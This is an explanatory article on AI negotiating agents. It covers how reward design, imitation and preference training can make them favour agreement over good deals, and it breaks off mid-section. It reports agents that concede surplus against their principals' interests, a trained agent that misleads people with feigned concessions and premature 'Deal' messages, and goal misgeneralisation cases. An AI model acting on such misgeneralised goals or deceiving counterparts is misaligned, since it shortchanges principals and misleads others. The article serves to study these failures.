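# Reward for agreement and reward for the stated goal: how an AI negotiator can pursue the wrong target

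## What does it mean for an agent to seek agreement instead of a good deal?

An AI negotiating agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that bargains on someone's behalf. It reads the other side's messages, makes and answers offers, and can accept a deal or end the talks. Researchers test such agents on price haggling, job offers and licensing contracts. One fault they look for is behaving as if the task were to reach any deal, when the instructions were to reach a good one. An agent with this fault closes nearly every negotiation and may never break a rule, but it gives up much of the money to the other side.

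### A sale at $460

Suppose the owner of a used camera tells an agent to sell it for as much as possible. A dealer in town will pay $400 at any time, so the owner should accept nothing lower from anyone else. Another buyer is willing to pay up to $600, but the agent doesn't know this. The buyer offers $430, the agent asks for $480, and a few messages later they settle at $460.

The owner here is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it negotiates, and the buyer is the *counterpart*. The dealer's standing offer is the owner's *outside option*: what a party gets if there is no deal. Negotiation teachers call the best such option the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It fixes the owner's *reservation price*, the worst price a party should accept, at $400. The buyer's reservation price is $600. Between the two lies the *bargaining zone* (often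 ZOPA, for "zone of possible agreement"), the range of prices that both sides should prefer to no deal. A party's *surplus* is how much better the deal is for it than its reservation price, and its *surplus share* is that surplus divided by the width of the zone:

seller's surplus share = (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 60 / 200 = 30%

The buyer keeps the other 70%, or $140. If the buyer's limit had been $380, the zone would have been empty and the right result would have been no sale.

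The same quantities apply to contracts with many terms. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises, uses payoffs instead of prices. It measures each side's surplus above its outside option and divides it by the combined surplus. In a job offer, the parties can increase the combined surplus by trading concessions on issues they weigh differently. When they negotiate only the price, the combined surplus is fixed, and every dollar the agent gives up goes to the buyer.

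A reservation price is rarely as easy to determine as it is when a dealer has made a cash offer. The Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Basics* (2012), a guide from Harvard Law School, describes a man whose business partner offered him $8.5 million for his shares. He thought his fair share was $10 million, so he refused and went to court. His lawyers gave him a 70% chance of winning $10 million and a 30% chance of ending up with $3 million, and going to court would cost $500,000. His outside option was therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 = $7.4 million, and refusing the offer cost him an expected $1.1 million. Because refusing a deal can be a mistake, a high rate of agreement is not a fault in itself. The Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* page says a well-founded limit prevents both accepting a deal worse than the outside option and rejecting one that is better. The camera agent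 made neither mistake, but its principal may still have reason to complain.

### What "win the deal" asks for

Whether $460 is a poor result depends on what the owner wanted, and everyday instructions don't make that clear. In sales, winning a deal means closing it. Corbit's *win rate*, a guide from the sales-software company Salesforce, defines the term as the percentage of qualified opportunities that end as "closed-won" deals. A team with 200 opportunities a quarter that raises its rate from 20% to 25% wins ten more deals. The formula doesn't include price, so the camera agent has a perfect record at $460 and would have had the same record at $401.

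An owner who says "win this one" may want the highest price, but if the buyer is a regular customer, the owner may care more about the next ten sales. These two aims conflict to some degree, even when machines negotiate. In 3,270 multi-issue deals between AI agents, Zhu and colleagues compared each side's share with its reputation, which a language model scored from the transcripts. A reputation lead of one standard deviation was associated with a share about 1.8 percentage points lower, though this effect is small and only a correlation.

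Or the owner may need the cash today. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra model haggle over an item. In some runs, they told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". The prices shifted, as bargaining theory predicts for an impatient party. If the owner is in a similar hurry, a deal at $460 within a few messages could fully satisfy the instruction.

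A complete instruction would remove the doubt by naming what to maximise, the limits, the value of no deal and the cost of delay. The standard seller's prompt that Deng and colleagues wrote comes close. It tells the agent to get the highest possible price, sets a minimum, says the agent would rather end the conversation than go even slightly below it, and describes the agent as patient. The prompt insists on the minimum because agents in earlier trials tended to compromise on it and sometimes treated it as a target. An agent that aims for a $400 minimum would already count $460 as a success.

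An instruction needs to state both the limit and the value of no deal, even when they are the same number, as they are for the camera. An agent given only the limit could keep to $400 and still treat ending without a deal as a failure. It also needs the value of no deal to know that this is an acceptable outcome.

Principals most easily forget delay, which can change whether an agent was right to accept a deal. Economists usually model it with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A deal reached t rounds from now is worth δᵗ times its surplus. Suppose the camera agent could have sold for $500 by holding out for two more rounds, raising the owner's surplus from $60 to $100. With δ = 0.9, the later deal is worth 0.81 × 100 = $81 now, so the agent closed too soon. The agent was right to take $460 if δ = 0.7, because the later deal is then worth only $49. Deng and colleagues described their agents'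 patience to them only in words and later estimated the discount factor from the prices.

Speed alone is a poor sign that an agent is seeking agreement instead of a good deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, compares language models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal offers gains from trade. Since a quick agreement is rational under that benchmark, judging the agent also requires looking at the price it accepted.

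### Stated goal, reward and learned goal

Even a perfect instruction settles only what the principal asks for, and people who send others to negotiate have long known that the negotiator may want something else. The Program on Negotiation describes Frank, a newly hired executive whom an equipment manufacturer sent to win a contract with a holiday resort. Asked later about his alternative to a deal, he first gave the company's, which was to look for another big contract that would show off its equipment. Pressed further, he said his own was probably to look for another job, which gave him a reason to close the deal that his employer did not share.

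A language model has no job to lose. The corresponding pressure, if there is one, comes from training, and to discuss it one has to keep three things apart:

- The *stated goal* is what the principal's instruction asks the agent to achieve.
- The *reward* is the numerical signal that training pushes a model to increase.
- The *learned goal* is the outcome that the trained model's behaviour in fact tends towards.

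The camera's owner asks for the highest price. But the developer may have trained the model months earlier with a reward that gives every completed sale the same score, whether the price is $460 or $590. This is *reward misspecification*, in which the reward scores something other than what its designers wanted.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a simple video game, CoinRun, in which it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical rewards throughout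 training, so the reward did not favour the first over the second. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that matches the correct reward in training but departs from it in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a faulty generalisation from it can occur together.

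A plain instruction in the prompt does not always make a model pursue the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the unknown values in a sum and then gives the answer. Each example had two unknowns. The prompt also told the model to answer once it knew all the values. Given "6 + 2", where nothing is unknown, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and only then answered 8. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question first", which nobody had stated.

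Anyone with access can read the stated goal in the prompt and the reward in the training code. The learned goal isn't written down, so the only direct evidence of it is what the agent does. Shah and colleagues therefore define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the model need not contain any representation of a goal or any "desire" to pursue it. In CoinRun, "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" both explained the first results, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour one. Goals are even harder to infer in language models, because their beliefs are just as uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many attributions of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact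 about which of them is correct.

Some researchers prefer to look inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to judge an agent's goals, partly because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. They had a language model steer through a grid towards a target square, and they decoded a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a decoded map shows where the model places the target, and the researchers still had to compare the map with the model's moves to learn whether the model acted on it.

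"The model wants agreement" is shorthand for a pattern across many situations. An agent of this kind would close a deal almost whenever it can, make concessions when the counterpart merely stalls, and get no better price when its principal has a better outside option. A single camera sale at $460 can't establish this pattern, because the agent may have guessed that the buyer would stop at $470. Average results don't settle the question either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much surplus as people did, but the people tended to trade within limits of fairness, while the models resorted to "concessionary, acceptance-seeking proposals".

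### Two ways to fail

An agent that leans towards agreement can fail its principal in two ways. It can accept a deal that is worse than none, for instance by selling the camera for $380 when the dealer would have paid $400. If the bargaining zone is empty, any deal is a *false agreement*, which leaves at least one side worse off than no deal would. The agent can also concede too much inside the bargaining zone, as it did at $460. That deal is within every limit, so checking the limits will not reveal the problem, and the agent's *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, will look excellent.

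Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, measured the two separately. They pitted 13 language models against a simulated counterpart whose reservation price only the evaluators knew. No deal counts as zero, so in negotiations where a deal is possible

average surplus share = deal rate × average share in the deals that closed

This comes to 0.999 × 0.523, or about 0.52, for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and 0.993 × 0.699, or about 0.69, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao reached agreement slightly more often but gained far less. Each model also played 600 negotiations with an empty zone. Of the 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus reached a false agreement there, and it did so once.

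On this test, deals worse than no deal have almost disappeared, but the loss inside the zone remains large and varies from model to model. It is less clear how much of that loss reflects a wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent only a reservation price as a hard limit and left its broader bargaining behaviour open, so a low share is weaker evidence here than it would be from an agent with complete instructions. The limit was also a single number, which is easy to compare with an offer. Zhu and colleagues set a harder test, the sale of a site where the two price ranges overlap but no price can resolve the conflict, because the seller insists on preserving the current use and the buyer insists on complete freedom to change it. They ran 232 models, many of them far from the frontier, through the exercise six times each, with copies of the same model on both sides, and only 149 walked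 away every time.

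## Why does a reward for agreement produce worse deals?

A seller's average result depends on how often it closes a sale and how much each sale brings in, but a reward for agreement depends only on whether a sale closes. Whenever a lower price makes a sale more likely, an agent can raise its expected reward by cutting the price, even if its principal earns less on average.

### What the reward leaves out

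Every negotiation ends either with a deal or without one, so the expected surplus is an average over the two outcomes:

expected surplus = P(deal) × average surplus in a deal + P(no deal) × surplus without a deal

Ending without a deal leaves a surplus of zero, so the last term disappears:

expected surplus = P(deal) × average surplus in a deal

Zhang and colleagues split their TERMS-Bench scores in the same way.

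Now suppose the camera's owner can choose between two agents. The buyer will still pay up to $600 and the dealer still offers $400. The firm agent holds out for $550 and loses one sale in five because the buyer sometimes gives up. The yielding agent settles at $460 and almost always sells.

| | Firm agent | Yielding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $550 | $460 |
| Surplus per sale | $150 | $60 |
| Deal rate | 80% | 99% |
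| Expected surplus | $120 | $59.40 |
| Expected reward at 1 per sale | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A reward of 1 for each sale prefers the yielding agent, which earns the owner half as much.

A reward can have this effect even if it has no explicit term for agreement. Suppose the developer scores an agent by the sale price, with zero if there is no sale. The firm agent averages 0.80 × 550 = $440 and the yielding agent 0.99 × 460 = $455.40. The yielding agent scores higher because an unsold camera counts as worthless, although the dealer would pay $400 for it. If the score included the dealer's $400 whenever there was no sale, the firm agent would average $520 and the yielding agent $459.40.

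This assumes that a lower price brings more sales, which isn't always true. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five language models played 15,000 price negotiations against one another. The best performer had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. It opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps. The most accommodating buyer had the lowest surplus share of any buyer and also the lowest deal rate. A reward for agreement would not have penalised the best bargainer, but it would have given a weaker one no reason to improve its prices. Conceding is probably the easiest way for a weak bargainer to close more sales.

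### Mixing agreement with surplus

A developer who cares about both can score agents on a mixture, with weight w on agreement and 1 − w on surplus share. The firm agent takes 75% of the zone when it sells, or 60% on average. The yielding agent takes 30% when it sells, or 29.7% on average. Their scores are:

firm: 0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.20w

yielding: 0.99w + 0.297(1 − w) = 0.297 + 0.693w

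The two agents score equally under the mixture when 0.303 = 0.493w, which gives w ≈ 0.61. The firm agent scores higher below that weight, and the yielding agent scores higher above it.

The threshold seems comfortably high. The mixture ranks agents as if each received its surplus plus a fixed bonus for every sale. At w = 0.61, that bonus is about $319, which is more than the $200 width of the camera's entire bargaining zone.

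But a real agent isn't restricted to two prices, and a much smaller bonus can move it part of the way. Suppose the agent knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $400 and $600, and that it must name one final price p. The chance of a sale is then (600 − p)/200. With a bonus B for each sale, the expected reward is

(p − 400 + B) × (600 − p) / 200

This is highest at p = 500 − B/2 for any bonus up to $200, so each extra dollar of bonus lowers the asking price by 50 cents.

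| Bonus per sale | Best price for the agent | Chance of a sale | Owner's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | 50% | $50 |
| $40 | $480 | 60% | $48 |
| $100 | $450 | 75% | $37.50 |
| $200 | $400 | 100% | $0 |

A small bonus for agreement barely reduces the owner's gain, but a large enough one eliminates it. As the bonus grows, the deal rate rises from 50% to 100%, so a developer who watched only the deal rate would think the negotiator was steadily improving.

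The bonus also lowers, in effect, the agent's reservation price. Since p − 400 + B equals p − (400 − B), an agent with a $100 bonus bargains exactly as if the dealer had offered only $300, even if the prompt states the right reservation price.

### When no deal is the right result

If the buyer's limit is $380, a sale at that price costs the owner $20. A pure agreement reward gives this sale a 1 and the correct refusal a 0. If the reward is the surplus plus a bonus for agreement, the agent gains from the sale once the bonus exceeds $20. The $40 bonus that cost the owner only $2 in the earlier example is therefore large enough to produce a false agreement here. With a $319 bonus, any sale above $81 would raise the agent's reward.

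The deal rate is especially misleading when some negotiations have no price acceptable to both sides. This was true of about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated, so an agent that never made a mistake would close a deal in at most about 65% of them. An agent that accepted anything could approach 100% and would score higher under a reward for agreement.

Some recent training rewards also do little to discourage bad deals. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) penalized ending without a deal so heavily that even the worst possible contract scored better. Bergemann and colleagues used a reward whose surplus component was zero both for a correct refusal and for a sale at a loss.

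### Changing the reward and keeping the task

An older experiment shows how much changing the reward can change the way an agent bargains. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues trained agents on DealOrNoDeal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. If the players fail to agree, both score zero.

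Alice, the agent in training, was a small neural network that first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised against a fixed partner, Bob. They exchanged simple moves rather than sentences, such as proposing a division, insisting on it or agreeing. After each negotiation, the language model GPT-3 judged whether Alice had bargained in a particular style. Its prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation, but no definition of the style. Alice received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

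| Style | Definition the researchers used to check it | Alice's points minus Bob's | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 100% |
| Versatile | Alice never repeats a proposal | +0.17 | 98% |
| Stubborn | Alice keeps repeating a proposal | +1.36 | 82% |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 88% |

Against the same partner, the competitive agent's advantage was almost six points higher than the push-over agent's. In one example, the players divided a book, a hat and three balls. The hat was worth 7 points to each player. Alice also valued each ball at 1 point, and Bob valued the book at 3. Playing Alice, the push-over agent took the balls and let Bob have the rest, losing 3 to 10. The competitive agent insisted on the hat and all the balls and won 10 to 3. The stubborn agent kept asking for the hat and one ball until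 the talks ended without a deal, and both sides got nothing.

None of these rewards was for agreement itself, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about such a reward. Still, by the researchers' definitions, neither the push-over nor the competitive agent could succeed without a deal, because failed talks leave the players level at zero. The two styles differed because their rewards favoured different divisions of the points. If a reward doesn't depend on the division, other influences on the agent determine it, including how readily the other side accepts.

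The agreement rates fit the expected trade-off, but the spread around them is wide, about 6 percentage points for the competitive agent and 12 for the stubborn one. The table also doesn't show which agent would have served a principal best, because an agent can increase its lead over Bob by making Bob worse off, without raising its own score.

### People whose pay depends on closing

Estate agents have long worked under a reward much like the sale-price score in the camera example. They typically earn a percentage of the price, and nothing if the house doesn't sell. Suppose an agent personally keeps 1.5%. If the agent holds out for another $10,000 and gets it, most of the money goes to the owner and $150 goes to the agent. The agent also does much of the extra work and may lose the whole commission if the buyer leaves.

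*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes of their own that they sold. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent on a 1.5% commission would receive about $167 of that.

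Pay explains this gap better than lack of skill does, because agents evidently know how to get the higher price. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Agents may own houses that are nicer in ways the data missed, or they may be in less of a hurry than their clients. Levitt and Syverson also stress that agents know more about the market than their clients do, and can use that knowledge to persuade them to sell too cheaply and too quickly. The camera's owner has the same problem, because a sale at $460 looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the buyer would have paid $600.

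### People who settle without being paid to

People also accept bad deals when closing earns them nothing extra. In *The agreement bias in negotiation*, Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010) ran two experiments on a property sale with an empty bargaining zone, meaning the two sides' interests were so far apart that both should have walked away. Teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people who negotiated alone. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, a later version of the study, uses "agreement trap" for a deal that is worse than the negotiator's best alternative.

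The study found some support for two explanations. One is poor judgement. A teammate helped most in the role with the most information to process. The other is a wish to be liked. People negotiating alone came across as more agreeable than teams did, and agreeable negotiators were more likely to reach a deal.

Even these explanations may not be complete. According to SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015), the researcher Pinkley and her colleagues originally assumed that people would accept a poor offer only if they were confused about its value or concerned about the relationship. The experiments in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, by Ece Tuncel, Pinkley and others, cast doubt on that. In one of them, participants made nine choices about how to split points with a stranger they would never meet, so they had no relationship to protect. The numbers were simple, and each time one option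 gave them fewer points than the stranger and the other gave them more. Participants chose the smaller share 3.99% of the time when it was labeled "Option A", and 24.55% of the time when it was labeled "Agreement" and the alternative was labeled "Impasse", according to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Mistakes*.

Another of their experiments separates this psychological pull from pay more clearly. MBA students bargained face to face for results that counted towards their course grades. In about 75% of the pairs that agreed, one side accepted a deal that hurt its own result. A better commission scheme could remove an estate agent's reason to sell early, but these students already had a direct reason to refuse bad deals. Tuncel and colleagues found that the main motive was a dislike of impasse, which was stronger than the attraction of agreement.

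Classroom results may exaggerate the tendency, because the exercises push people towards a deal. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 matches for words that indicate agreement, against 232 for words that indicate impasse. Some exercises also set artificially high penalties for failing to agree. In one popular case, the parties share $18 million if they agree, while an impasse costs the buyer $12.5 million and the seller loses six months. People walk away much more readily outside the classroom. On eBay, 55% of 25 million negotiations ended without a deal. This objection applies less to the experiment with the labels, because the researchers were testing the effect of the wording.

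### When a lower price is worth it

A principal can reasonably prefer an agent that closes more deals for less money each, and holding out is sometimes a mistake even if only surplus matters. Bergemann and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to bargain as either buyer or seller, first on example negotiations and then with a reward. After the examples, the model as seller closed only 49.3% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 where a deal was possible. Even if it took 68% of the surplus in each deal, the top of the range the researchers report for sellers at this stage, its average share across those negotiations was at most 34%. After training with the reward, it closed 99.0% and took 40.2% of the surplus when it did, for a higher average share of about 40%.

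Delay strengthens the case for closing, but yielding earns more only if the delay is costly enough. In the camera example, if the firm agent's sales come k rounds later than the yielding agent's, they are worth δᵏ × $120 today, where δ is the discount factor per round. The yielding agent earns more only if δᵏ is below 0.495. With three extra rounds, δ must be below about 0.79. Time also matters if the agent has other cameras to sell. If each firm negotiation takes more than about twice as long, the yielding agent earns more per hour, though this matters less for software that can run many negotiations at once.

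Estate agents do badly on the same test. Selling a client's $300,000 house 9.5 days earlier at the lower price makes sense only if waiting costs the client about $1,170 a day. Some sellers are that desperate, but probably not many. When delay does matter, a developer can penalize it directly. Tabacof and Joglekar subtract up to 0.05 from the reward when a negotiation runs long, and they penalize failure to reach a deal separately.

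Repeat business can justify a bonus for agreement if the bonus matches what a sale is worth to the principal. If a sale at either price brings the owner the same future profit, the yielding agent is the better choice only when that profit exceeds $319. The case for the bonus is much stronger if the low price is what brings the buyer back. If a buyer who paid $460 returns and one who paid $550 never does, the future profit needs to be only about $61. One more sale on the same terms has an expected surplus of $59.40, which falls just short, but two would be enough.

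Some principals will want the softer agent anyway. When Kwon and colleagues asked ten people to choose a style for their own negotiator, four picked styles such as "polite", "considerate" or "push-over". Schweinsberg and colleagues acknowledge that an impasse can damage relationships and reputations. But they point out that a poor agreement can also be unstable, lead one side to sabotage it or end in litigation, and that this can do more harm than having no deal.

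## How can a model come to favour agreement when nobody asked for it?

An agent can learn to seek agreement even if its developer never rewards agreement. Most language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, then learn to give answers that people prefer, and many then practise tasks for a reward. Each stage can teach a model to favour agreement. Even a correct reward can leave the habit in place if the practice cases are too similar.

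### Copying people who usually agree

A model that learns to predict human dialogue picks up the speakers' habits. For *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between pairs of online workers playing the game of books, hats and balls that Kwon and colleagues later used. Every game had at least one division that gave both players points, and players who failed to agree got zero, so walking away was never the best joint result.

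The workers agreed in 80.1% of the conversations, and the set-up encouraged them to. They could agree at any time but could not end the talks without a deal until ten turns had passed. They earned $0.15 per conversation and another $0.05 for a maximum score, so they could earn more per hour by settling quickly.

A small neural network then learned to continue these conversations word by word. It wrote fluently, but Lewis and colleagues found it "overly willing to compromise". In the deals it made with people, it averaged 6.2 points to their 7.6.

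A model can come to favour agreement partly because there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one. Suppose that, at some point in a negotiation, people accept 40% of the time and always write "deal". The other 60% of the time they make a counter-offer, in 30 wordings with a probability of 2% each. "Deal" is then the most likely single message, although people usually counter. Developers often adjust a model to favour its more likely choices. Lewis and colleagues used a setting that, if each message were a single choice, would square every probability before rescaling. Acceptance would have a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and all the counter-offers together would have 30 × 0.02² = 0.012, so the agent would accept 93% of the time.

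The researchers tried two ways of making the agent pursue its own points. In reinforcement learning, the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own score as the reward. In look-ahead, the agent drafted ten messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of each and sent the message with the best expected score. In the table, the agent's points come first and failed talks count as zero.

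| Agent | Points against the imitator | Agreement rate | Points against people | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The imitator's fault showed in how the points were divided, not in the deal rate. It reached deals with people slightly less often than they did with one another. Against the imitator, the tougher agents scored more and closed more deals, because it gave way. Against people, the agent with both improvements won more points than they did but failed to reach a deal in more than four negotiations in ten, because people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agent trained with reinforcement learning alone scored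 lower against people than the imitator did. Its practice partner had given in too easily for it to learn that repeating a demand can end the talks.

The agents that pursued points also learned to mislead without being programmed to. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the two hats, at 5 points each, first asked for everything except the ball, including four books. When the person objected, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, kept the hats and won 10 to 6. Some agents also began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, possibly because partners in the training data rarely kept bargaining after those words.

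Whether imitation produces a soft bargainer depends on whom the model imitates. Bergemann and colleagues trained their models on example negotiations in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself. Training on these examples roughly doubled the models' surplus share but lowered their deal rate. Current language models learn first from far more varied text than either study used. This text plausibly contains more completed deals than abandoned ones, and models may pick up the habit of closing deals, but these experiments don't measure that.

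### Pleasing whoever is speaking

After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to choose agreeable answers, the chat model becomes more agreeable. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to.

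In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame preference training for language models that close many deals on thin margins. They cite a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views. Extending that finding to bargaining is an inference, because Liu and colleagues compare finished models that differ in many ways besides their preference training.

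More direct evidence comes from asking people to judge negotiations. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between language models and asked which was better. They then fitted a score for the buyer to the answers. It has three parts, each worth at most about one point:

- the buyer's surplus share, with a weight of 1.01
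- how far the price fell from the seller's opening demand, with a weight of 0.88
- how closely the purchase matched the item the buyer wanted, with a weight of 1.10.

The largest weight is on getting the item. When only one item is for sale, any deal earns full credit for that part, so a buyer that pays its entire limit and gains nothing still scores at least 1.10 out of 3. Since the limit already reflects what the item is worth to the buyer, the extra credit works like a bonus for agreement. The judges' choices were more reasonable than this suggests, because they compared negotiations over several products, where a buyer can end up with the wrong one.

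Oh and colleagues also trained the model gpt-oss-20b to imitate the negotiations that people preferred. Its deal rate as a buyer rose from 65.3% to 93.1% when several products were for sale, but hardly changed when there was only one (89.3% to 89.6%). Learning from human preferences can therefore make a model agree more often. The increase may have been an improvement, since a buyer that fails to close a third of its negotiations probably misses some good deals.

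It is less clear whether deference to a user carries over to a counterpart. In ordinary use, the model is supposed to help the person typing. In a negotiation, the messages come from someone whose interests conflict with the principal's, but they may reach the model in the same form. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tell their buyer agent, "I play the role of seller and you play the role of buyer." This puts the counterpart in the user's place, so a habit of pleasing users would apply directly.

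The same study tested buyers against sellers with different manners, which gives a partial check. With a neutral seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning mode took 43.8% of the bargaining zone in the deals it made. When the seller begged for a better price, its share fell to 41.9% and its deal rate fell from 91.8% to 89.3%. With the begging seller, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about three percentage points of its share, and its deal rate fell from 91.8% to 82.6%. Both models closed fewer deals with the begging seller, though a buyer eager to please should have closed more, which counts against the researchers' description of the models as showing "artificial empathy".

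An insulting seller had a much larger effect, cutting GPT-5.4's share to 13.9%. The buyer may have conceded more because the seller was hostile. The instruction to be aggressive may also have made the seller hold out for more, which would have lowered the buyer's share even if the buyer had no tendency to please the seller.

### Scoring a signature as success

When a model practises a task for a reward, someone has to turn each outcome into a number. A simple grader might check only whether the agent booked the room or got the contract signed. Researchers sometimes treat agreement as success too. *AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), a student project that trained models partly on the dialogues about books and hats, describes the pairings with the highest agreement rates as the most successful.

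Recent work that trains language models specifically to bargain mostly avoids this mistake. Several of these projects reward the agent's own gain:

- Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to bargain with one seller, and in their multi-buyer study they trained a seller to deal with three buyers at once.
- *Learning to Sell* (2026) trains a seller with a catalogue of products.
- *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining, trains buyers and sellers.

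*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) instead has models discuss a question until they agree on an answer, and another language model grades the result.

| Study | Reward for a deal | Reward for no deal |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one seller | Buyer's share of the bargaining zone | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, three buyers | Seller's share of the margin at list price, up to 1 | 0 |
| *Learning to Sell* | Share of the whole catalogue's margin at list price | 0 |
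| *Used Car Salesbots?* | The trained agent's own normalised gain | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Seller's gain, from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best | −0.3 |
| *Learning to Negotiate* | Judge's grade for the agreed answer, from 0 to 5 | 0 |

A zero for no deal means different things in different rows. Zero is right if the reward measures surplus above a correct reservation price. In *Learning to Negotiate*, no agreed answer can score below zero, so holding out never scores better than giving in. That may suit a discussion meant to produce a joint answer, but it would be a poor reward for an agent that represents a principal.

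Tabacof and Joglekar's score of −0.3 for no agreement is the clearest departure from a neutral score. It has the same effect as adding 0.3 to the seller's reward for every agreement. Suppose a company has another customer whose offer is worth 0.2 on the same scale. The company should refuse a contract worth 0.05, but the reward favours accepting it. Tabacof and Joglekar list the missing outside option among the limits of their experiment.

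The penalty for no deal did not make the sellers give in easily. Of the four model sizes trained, the two largest gained mainly on price-like terms, where one side's gain is the other's loss. At the learning rate common to all four sizes, the buyer's loss amounted to 88% of the 12-billion-parameter seller's gain and 93% of the 31-billion-parameter seller's. The reward still rose with every improvement in the contract. Most negotiations also ended in agreement both before and after training, so the penalty rarely applied. A mistake in one part of a reward matters less when another part still rewards better terms.

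A correct reward can also produce an agreement-seeking agent for a while. In the multi-buyer study, the seller's training went through three stages. During the first 12 updates, it stopped offering prices below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of its negotiations. Between updates 12 and 30, its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but it still sold near cost, and until update 27 it captured only about 7% of the available margin in its deals. It also contacted fewer buyers, concentrating on whoever was closest to accepting. After update 30, it learned to find the buyer with the most money and hold out for a higher price, and by update 72 it captured about 68% of the margin. A developer who stopped training at update 27 would have had an agent that kept to its limit and had a rising deal rate but sold at poor prices, even though the reward treated agreement correctly.

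Training does not always follow this order. The buyer in the single-seller study first learned to make very low offers, which caused many talks to fail, and only later learned to close deals. The difference may come from how each model behaved before training. The untrained buyer opened close to its own limit, so lowering its offers brought an immediate gain, while the untrained seller was losing more reward by breaking its cost limit and failing to close.

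None of these projects gives the same reward for any agreement, whatever its terms. The concern about graders that only check for task completion therefore applies mainly to general-purpose agents, which may train on many tasks graded this way and later be asked to negotiate. This concern is based on reasoning about the reward, and no negotiation experiment supports it yet.

### When every practice case has a good deal in it

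A reward can be right in every training case and still leave open which goal the agent learns, as in the CoinRun experiment, where the coin was always at the end of the level. A negotiating agent might face the same ambiguity, as in the following hypothetical example.

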